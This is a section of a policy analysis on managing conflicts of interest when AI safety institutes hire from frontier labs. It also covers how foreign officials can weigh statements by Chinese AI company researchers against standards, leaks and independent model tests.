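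In June 2026 OpenAI hired Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. Ball had published his proposal for private certifiers the year before. His new job is not evidence that he wrote it to please a lab, but officials should treat his current advice on regulation as that of an OpenAI employee.

### Terms for one appointment

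Suppose AISI wants to hire a researcher from a frontier lab for two years at £145,000. The researcher has $20 million in vested shares and $10 million in unvested shares. The government could set four terms.

| Term | What it prevents | What it leaves | Why the researcher might refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell all AI company shares | Gaining when a test result raises a lab's share price | Loyalty, friendships and hopes of returning | An immediate tax bill, and no share in later growth |
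| Stay out of decisions on the former employer | Favouring it, or settling a grudge | A chance to help it by being hard on its rivals | Less to do, especially on the models the researcher knows best |
| Serve at least two years | Leaving with the institute's secrets after a few months | A change in behaviour as departure approaches | Skills and contacts at the labs go out of date |
| Wait a year before joining a lab | Moving straight from testing a company to working for it | An understanding that a job will be waiting | A year without a lab's pay |

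The sale has to cover shares in every AI company. A researcher who sold Anthropic shares and bought Alphabet shares would still own part of Anthropic through Google's stake. If a lock-up delays the sale, the institute should keep the researcher away from anything that could affect the share price until the sale is complete.

A government can make selling shares less painful by delaying the tax. US law generally forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own investments. If an official has to sell shares for this reason, the tax code can let them postpone capital gains tax by putting the money into government bonds or a diversified fund. But if the lab's share price doubled during the two years, the researcher would still miss out on $20 million before tax.

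US ethics rules also keep new officials out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency allows an exception. At an institute that tests five labs, this would exclude a researcher hired from one of them from about a fifth of the testing. The institute could still ask the researcher to write down how the old employer runs its evaluations and stores the results, and have someone else do the scoring. It should do this in the first month, while the researcher's knowledge is fresh.

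AISI cannot block model releases today. If Parliament gives it that power, recusing officials only from cases involving their former employer will work less well, because delaying one company's model helps the others. Anyone who recently worked for one of the competing labs should not help decide on any release.

The AI Security Institute has asked applicants to stay for at least 12 months. That is short for a body that spent five months building a single test network. Short appointments are also a problem if officials become friendlier to industry in their final year, as the commissioners did, because the final year is all of a one-year appointment and only a quarter of a four-year one. But a researcher who stayed for four years would know little about the labs' current methods by the end, so an institute needs both new recruits and long-serving staff.

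The last term depends on what the researcher is forbidden to do. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC on its clients' behalf for a year. POGO pointed out that he could still give his new colleagues "behind-the-scenes" advice. A tester's most valuable secret may be how next month's tests work, and a lab could use that knowledge without the tester contacting the government. A ban on joining a lab would therefore address the main danger, which a ban on lobbying would miss.

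von Knebel warns that such waiting periods can make it harder to recruit talented people. AISI could continue to pay the researcher during the year. That would raise the salary cost of the appointment from £290,000 to £435,000. If 20 people a year left for labs on these terms, it would cost £2.9 million, about 4% of AISI's annual £66 million. A year is also worth more in AI than in law, because a lab's newest models will probably have outgrown most of the tests that the researcher knew about. Researchers who go to a university or an independent evaluator need not wait at all, although they should still keep the tests secret.

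### Borrowing staff from companies

On a secondment, an employee works for the government temporarily and then returns to their employer. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, advertised senior posts as loans or secondments of 12 to 24 months. Canada plans to bring 50 leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into its public service through a similar scheme.

Secondments attract people who would never resign, but a secondment from a frontier lab breaks most of the terms above. The researcher's shares may keep vesting, the lab is holding their old job, and its managers will decide their next promotion. A secondment from a university has fewer of these problems, though the professor may have other industry ties.

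A government could still use people on loan from labs to train its staff or build testing software that outsiders can inspect. It should not let them choose which tests to run, score a model or see another lab's secrets. It also needs permanent staff to work alongside them, because otherwise it loses their expertise when the loan ends and has to ask the same company for a replacement.

### What capture would look like

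Hiring many former OpenAI staff would not in itself be capture. To show capture, an investigator would need to find a decision that harmed the public and trace it to a company's influence.

The method used on patent examiners would not work well at AISI because it relied on about a million applications, and AISI had studied just over 30 frontier systems by late 2025. An investigator would have to look at individual cases. Strong evidence would be a report that became milder without any new data after a lab complained, or a tester who gave a future employer fewer tests than its rivals without a technical reason. AISI can make such checks possible by keeping every draft and recording who asked for each change.

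No public evidence shows that AISI has softened a result for a company. Its Zero Energy test supported OpenAI's decision to give two models its highest rating for hacking ability. This is weak evidence of independence because OpenAI had already chosen the rating, although a company hoping for a quiet launch would not have wanted that result. As with METR, a case in which AISI publicly rated a danger higher than the developer did would be better evidence. AISI's need for early access could also make it reluctant to offend labs, even if it had never hired from one.

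The American centre gives more reason for concern. It has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to the White House. The story, which ABC News carried, also described critics' fears that the centre's findings might be altered or muted in deference to the industry. But it does not identify any finding that was changed.

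Any industry influence on the centre is unlikely to come through former lab staff at the top. Burns never took charge, and the two people who did came from government and a university. OpenAI has asked for the centre to get more money and support, which seems odd if the company fears the centre's findings. But Sam Altman has also asked Congress to fund testing instead of requiring approval before release, and a well-funded tester that cannot block a model may suit OpenAI well.

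Congress could find out more by requesting the unpublished assessments and all their drafts. It should ask who stopped publication and when, and which companies had seen each assessment by then.

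## Reading company researchers in Chinese policymaking

A foreign official can't subpoena a scientist at a Chinese lab, and has little chance of hiring one or seeing Beijing's unpublished drafts. The official has to work from public statements, leaks, private conversations and tests. It helps to know how Chinese companies take part in making rules, because their researchers may be describing a policy they helped write or one they have to obey.

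### How company expertise reaches the state

Standards committees do much of the detailed work. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes technical requirements that support the rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the CAC as slow to issue new binding AI laws but influential through TC260. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that the committee's AI safety group discussed 16 proposed standards in May 2026 with over 350 representatives of more than 200 organisations.

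The industry ministry has its own AI standards committee. TechNode's *China’s Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024) names four of its 41 members from large companies: Ma Yanjun of Baidu, Zhu Hongru of Alibaba's cloud business, You Fang of Huawei and Jiang Jie of Tencent. Jiang ran Tencent's AI Lab, but Zhu and You managed their companies' standards work, so those two resemble the policy staff American labs send to hearings. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the committee had more than 800 member organisations a year later, and thinks it may compete with an older AI committee under the market regulator.

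The ministry also guides the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. CSET's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* found that the state sometimes uses the alliance to choose which companies get subsidies. The alliance's voluntary pledges can be an early sign of regulation. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) traces China's rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms to recommendations that the alliance's working groups made in 2019 and 2020.

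A few founders meet national leaders. In January 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, to comment on the government's draft annual work report. On 17 February Liang attended President Xi Jinping's symposium for private entrepreneurs, where Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, spoke. An invitation shows whom the leadership favours, but state media publish too little of these discussions to show what the guests advised.

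Other company founders hold seats in national political bodies. Liu Qingfeng of the voice recognition company iFlytek is a deputy in the national legislature, and Zhou Hongyi of the security company Qihoo 360 is a member of the national consultative body. Both can submit proposals, but ministries do not have to adopt them. The CAC also announced an international committee of about 170 AI experts, with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, as chief expert (South China Morning Post's *Wuzhen summit*).

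### One standard from draft to adoption

In 2023 officials drafted a rule that would have required every source of training data to comply with China's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* reports that the rule would have set Chinese companies back by months, because they were training on material from the wider internet. The rule never took effect in that form.

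The measures that took effect in August 2023 require developers of public chatbots to register with the government. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI compares the process to licensing and counts 302 systems registered by the end of 2024. Developers have to submit a safety assessment, and in early 2024 TC260 issued a technical document setting out what it should cover.

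The committee chose that format because companies urgently needed guidance and the format did not require an open call for drafters. According to SESEC, Chinese and foreign companies could question the main drafters in closed sessions but had to email any formal comments. A few foreign companies objected. TC260 then invited organisations to help turn the document into a national standard. The draft it published in May 2024 left the list of drafters blank (TC260's *Cybersecurity Technology*), so the public could not see which companies were involved.

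The final text, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), came out in April 2025 and took effect that November. Developers must sample each data source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which include political content.

The standard lists 41 drafting organisations, including 23 companies, two of which belong to state-owned telecoms groups. The first six organisations are state bodies, laboratories and universities. Baidu comes seventh, Alibaba Cloud eighth, Huawei Cloud tenth and DeepSeek 17th. Tencent, ByteDance and Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, do not appear.

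This shows that companies had access to the drafting, but not how much they changed. A company can also want its name on a standard because the state rewards standards work (Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*). A company missing from the list may have emailed comments that changed the text. The standard also lists more than 80 individual drafters without giving their employers, so readers can't easily tell whether a company sent a scientist or a compliance manager.

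Comparing the drafts is more useful than counting names. A source with 4% forbidden material would have broken the rule proposed in 2023, but a developer can now use it after filtering. That change suited the companies, but it also suited officials who wanted China to catch up with the United States, so it doesn't prove that lobbying worked. Other changes went against the companies. The final standard has much more detail than the May 2024 draft on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. The standard's American translators doubted that China could enforce the stricter measures when its companies were competing so fiercely.

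### The safety commitments of December 2024

In December 2024 the industry alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The companies promised to attack their own models to find severe dangers, be open about what the models could and could not do, and set up teams to manage the risks. Singer found the wording close to that of the commitments Western labs had made in Seoul that May. Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had signed the Seoul commitments. The biggest difference is that the Seoul signatories promised to set limits on dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model crossed them.

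China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against treating the pledge as proof that China and the West worry about the same things. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese officials often use it for social stability and control of information. A researcher who says a model passed its *anquan* tests may mean that it avoids forbidden political topics, so an official should ask which tests it passed.

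The companies' follow-through is disputed. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that DeepSeek was missing from a second round in July 2025, and that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. A reader replied beneath the article that the second round was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had just published accounts of carrying out the first. Officials can read those accounts online, though they contain the companies' own claims about what they did.

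### What a Chinese researcher stands to lose

American labs depend on their government too. In June 2026, a directive forced Anthropic to take two models offline. But an American company can sue the government, fund candidates and criticise officials by name, and its employees can resign in public and testify against it.

Chinese companies have fewer ways to fight back. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the regulators halted the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant, which would have been the largest in history. Ma largely disappeared from public life for some time, although he was in the audience at Xi's symposium in 2025. Company researchers with far less money and fame than Ma have good reason to be careful about what they say.

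The state is also becoming an owner of AI companies. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account by four analysts of China's main AI conference that July, describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and valued on the expectation of state support. Private money still matters, as DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in 2026, including 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and 10 billion from Tencent (中华网, *梁文锋：不追求成为下一个字节或腾讯 克制与开源的战略选择*, 2026). When Liang speaks in public, he may be protecting his own investment, his standing with the government, or both.

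The interests of Chinese AI companies and their government often align. Developers told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe, because a lab short of computing power is more likely to skimp on testing. This could be true, but Chinese companies want the chips and their government wants the controls lifted, so they would probably make the argument either way.

### Bargaining and public warnings

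Chinese companies push back, usually in private. Graylin and colleagues report that developers find the existing rules burdensome and that start-ups planning to expand abroad often resist government requests for shares because state ownership can hurt them in foreign markets.

The government also consults companies before it acts. In July 2026 the commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about stopping foreigners from downloading the companies' model parameters, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. That month, lab leaders told Graylin they faced no government pressure to close their models. Graylin suggested that the labs had not heard of the plan, that officials disagreed about it, or that it was narrower than it sounded. The first explanation cannot apply to the three companies the ministry had consulted. China had adopted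 new export controls by the end of October. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* judged that these controls would not end open-weight releases, which makes it more likely that the plan was narrower than it sounded.

Some company researchers warn the public about AI. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a state-organised conference in Wuzhen that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to threaten some jobs within five to ten years and most of the rest within 20. The warning did not help DeepSeek sell anything, but it was about jobs across society and did not criticise the government or DeepSeek's models.

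No Chinese researcher has become as well known for leaving a lab in protest as Jacob Coxon or Daniel Kokotajlo. That is weak evidence that Chinese staff are content. Experts have included protection for whistleblowers in their draft of a Chinese AI law (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*), but they have no power to enact it.

### When a warning carries information

The date of a statement can matter as much as its content. In September 2026 TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which companies helped to draft under the CAC's guidance. The preface calls for vigilance about whether AI that improves itself could develop beyond human control. A researcher takes a risk by raising a worry like this before an official document endorses it, but raising it afterwards may only show loyalty.

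Suppose a foreign official thinks there is a 20% chance that a researcher is seriously worried about losing control of AI. Before the government endorses the worry, the researcher would mention it in public 30% of the time if worried and 2% of the time if not. The likelihood ratio is 15, so a warning raises the official's estimate to 79%. Silence lowers it only to 15%, because most worried researchers would also have kept quiet. After the endorsement, those figures might be 80% and 60%, and the same warning would raise the estimate from 20% to only 25%.

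| What a company researcher says | How much it tells a foreign official | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We support safe and controllable AI" | Almost nothing, because the government says the same | Whether the company has delayed or restricted a model |
| "American chip controls make AI less safe" | Little, because it suits both the company and the state | How much computing power the company spends on safety tests |
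| "This clause is impractical" | Something about costs, and about what the company wants changed | The next draft |
| "We are a year behind the Americans" | More in private than in a plea for subsidies | Foreign tests of the company's models |
| "Our model failed this test" | A lot | The same test, run again on the published model |

### More candid channels

In May 2026 Liang spoke to investors behind closed doors for nearly four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript was authentic (Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but an investor in the company told a Chinese newspaper that it was (李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*).

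Liang said that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips (凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026)). He said the company could not afford to train a model as large as the world's largest even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. Founders do not usually tell investors that their money is not enough, though he may have been preparing to ask them for more. He also predicted that AI would eventually develop its own next version, and presented this as a step in the company's plan. Four months later, TC260 described much the same prospect as a reason for vigilance.

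Researchers also complain about the chip shortage in private. Nearly every AI researcher two American visitors met in China raised it, according to Lawfare. This matches what Liang told investors, so the shortage is probably real even though complaining about it is useful.

Events designed for foreigners deserve more caution. China's AI safety association, launched in Paris in February 2025, brings together respected scientists and state-backed institutions. But in October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues found it had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website. Its members can explain Chinese thinking to visitors, but an official who wants to know what Chinese companies must do should read TC260's standards.

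Technical papers are often better sources than speeches. When DeepSeek published a paper on its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, it added details about training data and safety in response to reviewers. If a lab describes a method in enough detail for others to repeat it, they can also check whether the lab exaggerated its results.

### Checking claims against tests

In the UK institute's hacking tests of open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were four to seven months behind closed frontier models, a much smaller gap than Liang estimated. He may have been thinking of American labs' unreleased models, or more of computing power than of hacking.

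Published scores also need checking. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on most benchmarks, according to OODA Loop. A joint American and British evaluation found it roughly equal to the best American models of about six months earlier, as Lawfare reported. These results can both be true because Anthropic already had stronger models than Opus 4.8.

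Chinese institutions publish some unflattering results themselves. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). A state body has little to gain from embarrassing leading Chinese companies, so these results are fairly credible. But Chinese tests focus more than foreign ones on compliance with domestic laws and values (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*), so a low risk rating may not cover the dangers a foreign government cares about.

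The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for more of those dangers. In 2025 it used the UK institute's software to assess frontier risks in Chinese and foreign models, and published the results. It also builds its own models, so it has a stake in how rival models score. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can demand access to another company's model before release, so it depends on invitations, as METR does.

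Official names and titles are a poor guide to the work researchers do. In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), it grew out of a data team, and its work includes finding, cleaning and generating training data and judging its quality. A foreign official who meets its staff should ask how many of them test models for dangerous abilities, and whether they have ever delayed a release.
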